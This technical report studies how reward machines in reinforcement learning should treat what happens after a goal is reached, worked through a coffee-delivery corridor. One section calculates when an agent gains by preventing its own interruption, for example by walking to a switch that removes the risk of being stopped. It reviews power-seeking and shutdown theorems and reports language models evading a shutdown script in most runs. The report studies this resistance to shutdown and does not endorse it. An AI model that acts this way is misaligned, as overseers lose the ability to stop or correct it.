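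Some constructions do need q₁. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) add actions that change only the automaton's state, which they use for goals that concern infinite runs.

### The cost in states

The product has |S| × |U| pairs, not counting terminal machine states. On a grid of 100 cells, the two-state coffee machine gives 200 pairs, and the 1,024-state machine for collecting ten items gives 102,400. Alechina and Logan point out in *Lecture 2* that if the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf formula, the worst case for translation, so is the product's.

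Some pairs may be unreachable. In the corridor, only five of the nine can be reached, and Shehab and colleagues define policies only on the reachable pairs. Richer machines can increase the number of product states. The timed reward machines of *About Time* (2025) also use clocks, so a product state must include the clock values, and a single clock that counts from 0 to 20 can multiply the number of states by 21. The machines of Donnelly and colleagues can store numbers without an upper limit, which can make the product infinite. Tabular learning then has no guarantee of converging, and Donnelly and colleagues kept the number of machine states finite in their experiments.

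The number of pairs also affects how much experience an agent needs. An algorithm that treats each pair as an unrelated state has to learn the same corridor twice, once with coffee and once without. QR-Max, by Trapasso and colleagues, avoids this by learning the two factors of the transition probability separately. It is based on R-Max, which treats an action in a given state as known once it has been tried a fixed number of times.

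On a grid of 225 cells with four actions and a machine with ten states, R-Max on the product has 225 × 10 × 4 = 9,000 combinations to learn. With an illustrative threshold of 50 visits per combination, that takes up to 450,000 visits. QR-Max needs up to 225 × 4 × 50 = 45,000 visits to learn the environment. The machine is deterministic, so one observation of each transition is enough, and learning it takes at most another 225 × 10 = 2,250 visits. In tests on five maps with seven reward machines each, QR-Max was one to two orders of magnitude more sample-efficient than the other methods tested, including R-Max.

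### Labels read one step late

When the agent moves from s to s′, the machine in the corridor reads the label of s′, the new cell. Alur and colleagues do the same, as do Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Bozkurt and colleagues instead have the automaton read the label of s, the state the agent is leaving. This suits their purpose because a one-step delay does not affect whether something happens infinitely often.

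An error arises when someone writes a machine for one convention and runs it under the other. Here is the optimal route through the corridor with the correct reading and with the late one:

| Move | Pair if the new cell is read | Pair if the old cell is read |
|---|---|---|
| left | (0, coffee) | (0, no coffee) |
| right | (1, coffee) | (1, coffee) |
| right | (2, done), reward 1 | (2, coffee), reward 0 |
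| any | – | done, reward 1 |

With the late reading, the reward arrives on the fourth move instead of the third, and the value of the start state falls from 0.81 to 0.9³ = 0.729. If the environment ends the episode when the agent enters the office, there is no fourth move, so every policy earns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from.

A standard conversion can introduce this error. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) describes how to turn state labels into transition labels by moving each state's label to its outgoing transitions. The transition from cell 0 to cell 1 then has the label {coffee}, which is the late reading. A machine that expects labels on arrival needs each state's label on its incoming transitions instead.

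The late reading also produces (0, no coffee) and (2, coffee), the two pairs that the correct product rules out before the delivery. Either pair in a training log is therefore a sign of faulty labels. A delay is one possible cause, but the agent also ends up in (0, no coffee) if a detector misses the coffee. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses such faulty labels.

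A machine that reads labels on arrival misses the label of the starting state. If an agent begins in cell 0, for example, the machine never reads that first {coffee} label, because the agent did not move there. An LTL formula does take the starting state's label into account. Trapasso et al. and Shehab et al. fix this mismatch by adding a dummy step at reset, in which the machine reads the starting state's label before the agent acts.

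## Deciding what is paid after the goal is reached

The coffee corridor is small enough that we can compare different endings exactly. The agent starts in the middle cell, fetches the coffee from cell 0 and delivers it to the office in cell 2 on its third move. In every version below, the delivery earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The versions differ only in what the machine does after the delivery.

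### Five endings for one errand

After the delivery, the machine can stay in an accepting sink. A *silent sink* gives 0 at every step, and a *paying sink* gives a reward at every step. The designer can also end the episode, make later rewards depend on where the agent is, or send the machine back to its first state. The table gives the most an agent can earn in each case.

| Ending | After the delivery | Discounted return | Undiscounted total | Limit average |
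|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | The episode ends | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent sink | 0 at every step | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Paying sink | 1 at every step, wherever the agent is | 8.1 | infinite | 1 |
| Payment in the office | 1 at every step that ends in the office | 8.1 | infinite | 1 |
| Loop to the start | 1 for each new delivery | 2.36 | infinite | 1/4 |

If the sink gives a reward of 1 at every step, the agent receives 1 on the third move and on every later one, which raises its discounted return from 0.81 to 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. An agent rewarded only in the office can get the same return by staying in cell 2, which it does by walking into the end wall at every step.

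In the last ending, the delivery is a rewarded transition on a cycle of the machine, called a looping reward transition. After each delivery, the agent is in the office without coffee, so the next delivery takes four moves, two left and two right. The agent earns 1 on moves 3, 7, 11 and so on, for a return of 0.81/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.36.

An optimal agent makes the same first three moves in all five cases, so the larger returns do not mean better deliveries. Completing the task on move T is worth γ^(T−1) with a terminal state or a sink that gives no reward, and γ^(T−1)/(1 − γ) with a sink that repeats the reward on every later move. These values differ only by the constant factor 1/(1 − γ), so the same policy is best for all three in any environment where the delivery is the only source of reward.

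The choice between a terminal state and a paying sink does matter once there are other rewards. Suppose breaking a decoration brings a penalty of 0.5 on the first move, instead of ending the episode, and shortens a delivery from four moves to three. With a terminal state, the shortcut raises the value of the delivery from 0.729 to 0.81. This gain of 0.081 is smaller than the penalty, so the agent goes around the decoration. With a paying sink, the gain is 0.81, which is larger than the penalty, so the agent breaks the decoration. A designer can prevent this by reducing the paying sink's reward to 1 − γ = 0.1 per step, including the delivery step, which brings the value of the three-move delivery back to 0.81.

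### Latched and conditional payment

Once the delivery puts the reward machine in a sink state that keeps giving reward, nothing the agent does can take it out. Moving left and moving right are then both worth 10, so the reward gives the agent no reason to stay in the office, guard the coffee or do anything else in particular.

In the office, the machine's state still records the delivery, but each later reward also depends on where the agent is. Staying is worth 10. Stepping out and coming straight back is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the agent misses one reward. A stricter machine could move, as soon as the agent leaves, to a sink state that gives no reward, which would make leaving worth 0.

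Rewarding the agent only while it is in the office therefore changes the task from reaching the goal to maintaining it. The designer may have wanted coffee in the office once, but the optimal agent has a reason to stay there forever. If a second errand takes it out of the office for five steps, it gives up a discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1. The errand's reward, discounted to the time the agent leaves, must be greater than that for the agent to take it. If the sink state instead gives reward on every step wherever the agent is, any positive reward for the errand is enough.

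For some tasks this is the right behaviour. A robot that has to close a fire door and keep it closed should lose reward when the door opens. The formula G (p → $) of Thiébaux and colleagues similarly gives reward whenever p holds, regardless of whether p held earlier. The designer makes a mistake by using a condition on the present state to describe an event that only needed to happen once.

### When the payments grow without limit

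The total reward is infinite only if a positive reward keeps recurring, the run never ends and there is no discounting. With γ below 1, the return can't exceed the highest reward per step divided by 1 − γ. That limit can still be large:

| Discount factor | Terminal state or silent sink | Paying sink | Loop to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 2.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 98 | 24.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 998 | about 250 |

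As γ approaches 1, the value of a single delivery approaches its undiscounted reward of 1, while the values in the other two columns grow about tenfold with each extra 9 in γ. Designers often choose a discount factor close to 1 so that distant goals still influence the agent's behavior. If the machine's sink state gives reward at every step, the same choice makes the total reward after the goal far larger than the reward for reaching it once.

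Training logs can be misleading here because they usually record the undiscounted sum of rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that enters the sink and receives a reward of 1 on every step from the third onward collects 998, but the discounted return it maximises at γ = 0.9 is about 8.1. A time limit also keeps the undiscounted sum finite, and the next section covers the consequences.

### What an interruption costs

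If rewards continue after the goal, the agent loses something when the run stops. Suppose that after every step there is a 10% chance that someone switches the agent off, and that it receives nothing from then on. In the paying sink, the value V of continuing satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V

where one factor of 0.9 is the discount and the other is the chance of surviving the step. The solution is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Without the risk the value is 10, so removing the risk is worth 4.74 to the agent. For a reward r per step and a risk p, the value is r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). A risk of only 1% still costs 0.83.

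In the silent sink, the value is 0 with or without the risk, so removing the risk is worth nothing. The loop lies in between. Just after a delivery, the agent can expect later deliveries worth 0.9³/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.12, and loses all of that value if someone stops the run then. A 10% risk of being stopped at each step lowers the value to about 0.93.

| Ending | Value at the start: no risk / 10% risk | Value after the delivery: no risk / 10% risk |
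|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0 / 0 |
| Silent sink | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0 / 0 |
| Paying sink | 8.1 / 3.45 | 10 / 5.26 |
| Payment in the office | 8.1 / 3.45 | 10 / 5.26 |
| Loop to the start | 2.36 / 1.15 | 2.12 / 0.93 |

Reducing the reward per step does not remove the effect. At 0.1 per step, the rewarding sink is worth 1 instead of 10, and the same risk lowers its value by the same proportion, to 0.526.

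The paying sink and payment in the office have the same values in the table, but they differ in how much reward the agent gives up to reduce the risk. Suppose a switch in cell 0 removes the risk for good, and the agent is in the office after the delivery. With a paying sink, it keeps earning rewards as it walks to the switch, and the trip raises its value from 5.26 to 8.37. Under this scheme every action earns the same reward, so only an action's effect on the risk matters. An agent paid only in the office misses three rewards on the trip, and its value rises only to 5.90. If the risk were 5% instead of 10%, that agent would do better to stay in the office. An agent on the loop already passes through cell 0 on every lap.

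An agent in a silent sink has no reason to walk to the switch or to avoid it, so an optimal policy may do either. A designer who wants the agent to leave the switch alone must add a reward or penalty that makes touching it strictly worse.

### Before the goal is complete

Before the delivery, the agent has a reason to avoid interruption under all five endings. Even with a terminal state, a 10% risk of interruption per step lowers the agent's expected return from the start by 0.15, and guaranteed interruption lowers it by the full 0.81. With a sink that keeps giving reward, the 10% risk lowers it by 4.65, about thirty times the 0.15 lost with a terminal state.

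Each ending also gives the agent a reason to raise its chance of success. If a failed delivery gives no reward and ends the task, one extra move is worthwhile when it multiplies the probability of success by more than 1/γ, or about 1.11. The agent should therefore take an extra move to raise its chance from 80% to 90%, but not from 85% to 90%. The threshold is the same for the terminal state and both sinks.

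Penalties can reverse the incentive. In the Taxi problem, the taxi loses 1 per step until the drop-off, which earns 20. If it needs k steps before the drop-off step, its value is 30 × 0.9^k − 10. This is negative when k is 11 or more, so the taxi would do better if the episode ended immediately, which would give a value of 0.

"Complete" here means that the machine has registered the delivery. If the labels are unreliable, the agent may finish the errand while the machine's state is still uncertain. In *RM-VLM*, a vision-language model labels images and sometimes gets them wrong, so the software keeps a probability for each machine state. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in the expected total reward from the machine so far. If the machine gives 1 on delivery only, the agent receives 0.7 when the probability of a delivery rises from 0 to 0.7, and another 0.2 when it rises to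 0.9. If the probability falls, the agent loses reward. The undiscounted total therefore never exceeds 1, however often the probability rises and falls. At 0.9, the agent can still gain up to 0.1 by making the delivery clearer in the camera images.

### Optimal policies and shutdown

Researchers have separately studied whether optimal agents generally avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study MDPs in which the agent is rewarded for each state it visits. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

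In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent can start by entering a room on the left, entering a room on the right or moving to a shutdown state. They call shutdown a "terminal state", meaning that every action taken there leads back to it. The run continues, and the agent receives that state's reward at every step. In this report's terms, shutdown is closer to a sink that may give reward than to a terminal state. If shutdown gives the highest reward, the agent would choose it.

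The result depends on how many alternatives there are. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent gets an average of 1/2 per step. In the right-hand room, it can choose the better of two states and stay there, for an average of 2/3. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward can settle in any one of four states, and the shutdown state has the highest reward of the four only a quarter of the time.

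Turner and colleagues avoid relying on a particular distribution by taking any reward function and considering all the ways of rearranging its values among states. For every version in which the agent prefers the smaller set of options, swapping the rewards gives one in which it prefers the larger set. They conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, the "game over" screen is one state in which the agent can remain, and staying alive lets it reach thousands of others.

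*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses a convention closer to that of reward machines. A recurrent state is one the agent can return to forever, so it can collect that state's reward repeatedly, while it collects the shutdown state's reward only once. If the discounted number of visits to a recurrent state exceeds 1 and shutdown is optimal, exchanging the two states' rewards makes shutdown suboptimal. With n such recurrent states, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under at least n out of every n + 1 of the goals the paper considers.

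In the corridor loop, the agent first reaches a state on its third move and revisits it every four moves. With γ = 0.9, the state's discounted visit count is 0.81/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.36, which equals the loop's return. The count stays above 1 as long as γ is greater than about 0.79. Below that, one immediate reward is worth more than the whole series of rewards from the loop.

A reward machine specifies one reward function, so its designer can calculate the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown directly instead of asking what most reward functions favour. In a silent sink, all later rewards are 0. Swapping these rewards changes nothing, so the strict inequality in Krakovna and Kramar's proof fails and their argument gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown. In a paying sink, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown even if every other reward function would favour it.

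Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to drawing any conclusions from such counts. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour entering it. By this reasoning, one could solve the shutdown problem by adding states in which the agent counts sheep. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all of those states alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent maximises its own values, and that the behaviour of agents with rearranged values is weak evidence of how it will behave unless training could easily have produced those values.

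The silent sink supports this objection. On the office grid, it contains one product state for each cell. An agent in the sink can move freely among these states but has nothing to gain, because they all give a reward of 0.

Another theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, concerns the preferences of an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thorstad (2026) sets it out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Given some standard assumptions about rational choice, the agent prevents the press if it prefers what follows when nobody presses the button, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what follows one.

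In the corridor, the agent in a sink with positive reward compares 10 with 0 and prevents the press. The agent in a zero-reward sink compares 0 with 0, so the theorem doesn't predict that it will either prevent or cause the press. If each move also carried a fuel penalty of 0.01 and this agent couldn't stand still without a penalty, it would prefer the press and try to cause one. Designers often add such step penalties to speed up learning.

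Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens afterwards. A designer can break this assumption by adding a "button blocked" event to the labels and a penalty for it to the machine. If the sink keeps giving reward and the agent faces a 10% risk of being stopped, an immediate penalty of more than 4.74 is enough to deter a permanent block. If the agent is sure it will be stopped before its next reward, the penalty has to exceed 10.

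### Whether trained agents pursue reward

All of these calculations describe optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, so a trained agent may behave differently. In a footnote reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they also say they assume that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They consider this roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others.

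Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over eating the pizza. Turner argues that training on a reward does not by itself produce a reward optimizer, because the reward only changes the network to make some behaviours more likely. An agent trained to deliver coffee might just learn to deliver coffee. He later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. In 2023, he added a note to his older post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

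Others disagree about how widely the argument applies. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question, and cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

The objection is weaker for tabular Q-learning, because the agent chooses its actions by their estimated future reward. If it tries everything often enough, its table for the paying sink will contain the values 10 and 5.26. This requires that interruptions and ways of preventing them occur during training, and that the agent can observe both. An agent that has never encountered the switch in cell 0, for example, has no estimate of the switch's value.

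Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax the assumption of optimality in another way. They consider decision-making procedures ranging from optimal to random, and look for ones that are "retargetable", meaning that changing their parameters can redirect them to a different outcome. If more parameter settings lead to outcomes that keep options open, most settings will make the agent keep its options open, whether or not it maximises reward.

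Krakovna and Kramar apply this result to training. They assume that the agent learns a goal chosen at random from all those that would make its behaviour in training optimal, so states it never visited in training can have any reward. If the delivery is a terminal state, the agent never sees what follows, and training doesn't constrain what it might value there. With a silent sink, the agent does visit the states after delivery, and any goal it learns must at least fit what it does in them. Their other assumptions include non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. The random choice of goal is probably the hardest to defend, since training methods favour some goals over others.

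A small repeated reward can also make a learned policy fall short of the optimum, even when it shouldn't affect the agent's behavior. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tested this in a grid where the agent has to discover an invisible path. Success gives a reward of 1. In one version, the agent also receives 0.1/128 each time it re-enters a tile it already knows. With γ = 0.995, collecting this smaller reward forever is worth at most 0.16. Delaying success by one step reduces its value by 0.005 and adds less than 0.001 in repeated reward, so an optimal agent ignores the repeated reward.

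The extra reward distracted the trained agents. Five kinds of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes without it, but in only 2% to 7% with it. When the agents also received a bonus for exploring new places, their success rates were about the same with or without the extra reward. Bounding the total repeated reward therefore preserves the optimal policy but does not guarantee that an agent will learn it.

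Experiments with language models mostly concern behavior before the goal is reached. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models no longer resisted.

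These models still had problems left to solve, so a preference for finishing the task would explain the result as well as a preference for continuing to run. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to offer the shutdown after the last problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

### How different definitions handle the ending

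Published definitions of a reward machine differ on whether the machine can end an episode. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues defined it without terminal states. Their machine for the coffee task has four states. Two are sinks, one for a delivery and one for a broken decoration, and each has a single loop that gives a reward of 0 on every label. Their machine for the patrol task has no sink and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent completes the round of A, B, C and D. The learning algorithm stops an episode early only if the environment itself reaches a dead end.

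In their full account, a 2022 journal article, Toro Icarte and colleagues add the set F of terminal states. The optimal return is the same as with a sink that gives no reward, but learning is easier. The 2018 algorithm keeps a table of Q-values for each machine state, and three of the thirteen tables in its running example belong to such sinks. If those tables start at 1 instead of 0, the algorithm has to learn that the sinks have zero value. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, each round of updates lowers the estimates by 5%, so they take 45 rounds to fall below 0.1. Meanwhile, they inflate the estimated value of the delivery. With a terminal state, the update target for the delivery is just its reward from the start.

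The definitions also assign rewards differently. In the 2018 version, a simple machine gives one fixed reward for each pair of old and new states, whatever the label. A single "delivered" state therefore gives the same reward on every loop, so rewarding the agent only while it is in the office takes two states, one for inside and one for outside. In the 2022 version, the reward can depend on the label, so one state is enough.

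Two definitions from 2026 include an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure. In *RM-VLM*, both states are optional, and reaching either one ends the episode. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses a separate function that returns, after each step, whether the run has ended and whether the agent has achieved the goal. A run that has ended is either a goal run or a dead end, and any other run is incomplete. A machine is valid only if it reaches the accepting state on goal runs and reaches neither the accepting nor the rejecting state on incomplete runs. This classification doesn't cover runs that continue after the agent achieves the goal, so neither kind of sink can be an accepting state under this definition.

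In both definitions, the accepting and rejecting states belong to the machine's ordinary set of states, so they formally have outgoing transitions with rewards. Those rewards have no effect if the episode ends when the machine reaches one of these states. If the software ignores the accepting state and continues the episode, they determine whether the agent keeps receiving rewards while the machine stays there. Setting these rewards to 0 prevents the agent from collecting more after it reaches the goal.

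Shehab and colleagues define a machine without terminal states, and their runs continue forever. They also give the agent a bonus at every step equal to λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. With this bonus, a silent sink is no longer worth 0. In the corridor, an agent that chooses between its two moves at random has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, at every step. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, continuing forever in the silent sink is worth 0.1 × 0.69 × 10 = 0.69, and the agent loses that amount if someone stops the run. If the delivery ends the episode instead, the agent has no later bonuses to lose.

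## Ending episodes, time limits and shaping rewards

A training episode can stop for three reasons. The reward machine may reach a terminal state, as it does when the agent delivers the coffee. The environment may reach a terminal state of its own, for example when a robot falls over. Or the software may stop the run after a fixed number of steps, even though the task has not ended. Researchers call this third case truncation and the other two termination.

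The Q-learning target depends on which of these happened:

| What stopped the episode | What would have followed | Target for q(s, u, a) |
|---|---|---|
| The machine reached a terminal state | Nothing | r |
| The environment reached a terminal state | Nothing | r |
| The clock ran out | More of the task, from ⟨s′, u′⟩ | r + γ max_{a′} q(s′, u′, a′) |

The pseudocode of Toro Icarte and colleagues uses the target r for both kinds of termination and doesn't include a time limit, but some of their tasks end only when a time limit is reached. In one, a simulated cheetah runs back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, and the reward machine has no terminal state.

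### Truncation treated as termination

Suppose the coffee machine has a sink state that gives a reward of 1 on every step, so continuing is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. Suppose also that the software mistakenly uses only r as the target when the time limit is reached, which happens on a tenth of the steps in the sink. The learned value then settles near 5.26, the same as for an agent with a 10% risk per step of being switched off, because in both cases the target leaves out future rewards on a tenth of the steps. If the sink gives no reward, the mistake does no harm there, since the correct value is 0 anyway, but it still lowers the values of states before the delivery.

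An agent usually can't influence when a time limit ends a run, but it may be able to avoid being stopped by a supervisor. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a lander whose supervisor stops the run if the lander descends too quickly near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground instead of landing. In the paying sink, software that uses the target r at a stop gives the agent a reason to avoid stops even if nothing penalizes them, because each stop cuts off later rewards. If the software treats the stop as truncation, the learned value stays at 10 however often someone stops the run, so the agent has no learned reason to prevent stops. However, the value then no longer predicts the reward the agent will actually collect.

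### Deadlines and training limits

Whether a time limit counts as truncation depends on the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a limit that is part of the task, like the end of a timed race, from one that only makes training more convenient. At a real deadline, the target r is correct, but the agent must observe the remaining time to distinguish states that otherwise look alike but have different values.

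The paper's smallest example has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can't leave, and every later step gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time can do no better than stay in A.

They also trained three Q-learning agents on a grid with goals in opposite corners that gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move had a penalty of 1, standing still had none, and an episode lasted at most three steps.

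- The standard agent did not observe the time and used the target r at the cutoff. It headed for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time.
- The agent that observed the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it, and otherwise stood still.
- The third agent did not observe the time, but at the cutoff it added the estimated value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping. It learned to go to the more valuable goal, the best policy without a deadline.

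A designer can also build a deadline into the reward machine. For a ten-step deadline, the two-state coffee machine needs 20 states, one for each combination of progress and steps used, and it moves to a terminal state on the tenth step. The agent can then read the remaining time from the machine state, and the deadline is an ordinary termination.

Bootstrapping matters most for rewards that recur. In another task by Pardo and colleagues, the agent received a reward of 1 each time it pushed a cube to a target, and then a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the cutoff reached far more targets than the standard agent. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

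Longer episodes reduce the error but don't remove it. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the return lost by stopping n steps after the nominal limit is at most r_max γⁿ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. If rewards are at most 1, keeping the loss below 0.1 takes 44 extra steps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99.

The same confusion can distort evaluation. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a "truncation bias" in robotics, where evaluators underestimate a policy because they assume that a robot that ran out of time would never have reached the goal.

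### How software reports the ending

For years, the most common software interface, the Gym library, made this mistake easy by returning a single signal, "done", for both termination and truncation. Many programs multiplied the next state's value by (1 − done). According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. (DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.) Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, return separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals. The correct factor is (1 − terminated), according to Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*.

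Software that adds a reward machine to such an environment should report "terminated" if either the environment or the machine has reached a terminal state, and pass on "truncated" unchanged. If the agent delivers the coffee on the last step allowed, both signals are true and the target is r.

The software must also save the last pair ⟨s′, u′⟩ before it resets the environment. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast reinforcement learning computations, notes that after a truncation, the next value in the training data belongs to the next episode and can't serve as the continuation value. With a reward machine, that value would also come from u₀, so an agent cut off while holding coffee would learn from the value of not having any.

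### Step penalties and bonuses

Because a terminal state has value 0, a reward on every step can make ending the episode more or less attractive. Suppose each move in the coffee task costs 0.1, and a decoration stands next to the agent. Breaking it ends the episode with a return of −0.1. Delivering the coffee on move T instead has a return of

0.9^(T−1) − (1 − 0.9^T)

This is about −0.09 with eight moves to go, so the agent delivers, but about −0.18 with nine, so the agent does better to break the decoration. An extra penalty of 1 for breaking it would prevent this at any distance, since even endless step penalties add up to only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

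A bonus has the opposite effect. Suppose each move earns b and the agent is standing outside the office with coffee. Delivering earns 1 + b, while staying outside forever earns 10b, so the agent never delivers if b is greater than 1/9. At γ = 0.99, b greater than 1/99 is enough. If delivery led to a silent sink where the bonus continued, every run would gain the same amount and the best policy would not change.

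Such rewards can also arise by accident in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that some common formulas give only positive rewards and others only negative ones. Positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode, even in tasks that it should complete, and negative rewards encourage it to stop early, even in tasks where it should survive.

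*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a simple one in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add step rewards because a task like the coffee errand gives no feedback until the end. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policies. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and changes the reward to

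r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to 0. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy.

If the run ends, the first term remains and may depend on the agent's choices. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first earns 0, and its potential is 1,000. Entering the second earns 100, and its potential is 10. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards for entering them, leaving out the shared starting potential, are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers the state that earns 0. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops.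 With discounting, giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential is not enough, because the γ^N factor still rewards or penalizes ending early.

### Computing the potential from the machine

For a reward machine, software can compute the potential automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent may choose any label at each step. They start with a value of 0 for every machine state and repeat the update

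v(u) ← max_σ [δ_r(u, σ) + γ v(δ_u(u, σ))]

until the values stop changing. This procedure is called value iteration. It uses no information about the environment, so it works only for simple reward machines.

In the coffee task, u₁ (with coffee) has a value of 1, because the delivery can follow in one step. u₀ (without coffee) has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the terminal state has a value of 0. Toro Icarte and colleagues negate these values to get the potentials, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1 and the terminal potential is 0. In the table, "wait" means any move that leaves the machine in the same state, including a walk down the corridor.

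| Event | Extra reward, γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without coffee | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Pick up coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait with coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |

Shaping adds 0.9 to the return of every run from the start, so the optimal policy is unchanged even though breaking a decoration now earns 0.9. Waiting forever without coffee also earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, so the two are still tied, as they were at 0 before shaping. The best route through the three-cell corridor now earns rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2, for a return of 0.09 + 1.62 = 1.71, which is its original 0.81 plus 0.9. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*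 that single steps around a cycle may earn positive shaping rewards even though no full cycle gives a net gain.

Waiting earns the agent 0.1 per step with coffee and 0.09 without it, which Toro Icarte and colleagues say encourages the agent to fetch coffee. The incentive is weak, however, because the pick-up itself earns 0, less than a step of waiting.

*RM-VLM* uses the value without the minus sign, and computes it with a separate, smaller discount factor because one machine transition takes many steps in the environment. If that factor is 0.5, for example, the two coffee states have values of 0.25 and 0.5. A learner with γ = 0.99 then earns an immediate reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.25, or about 0.25, for picking up coffee, and a small negative reward for waiting. *RM-VLM* also uses images to estimate progress towards the next transition. When labels are unreliable, *Robust Reward Machine Learning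 and Execution in Noisy Environments* averages the potential over the machine states the agent might be in.

Either sign preserves the optimal policy, but the choice of sign affects early learning. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora (2003) that shaping a Q-table has the same effect as adding Φ to its initial values, if the agent chooses actions by comparing values within a state. Toro Icarte and colleagues start their tables at 2. With the negated potential, this is like starting an unshaped table at 1.1 without coffee, where the highest possible true value is 0.9, and at 1.0 with coffee, where it is 1. Without the minus sign, it would be like starting at 2.9 and 3, and the agent would have to lower its estimates much further.

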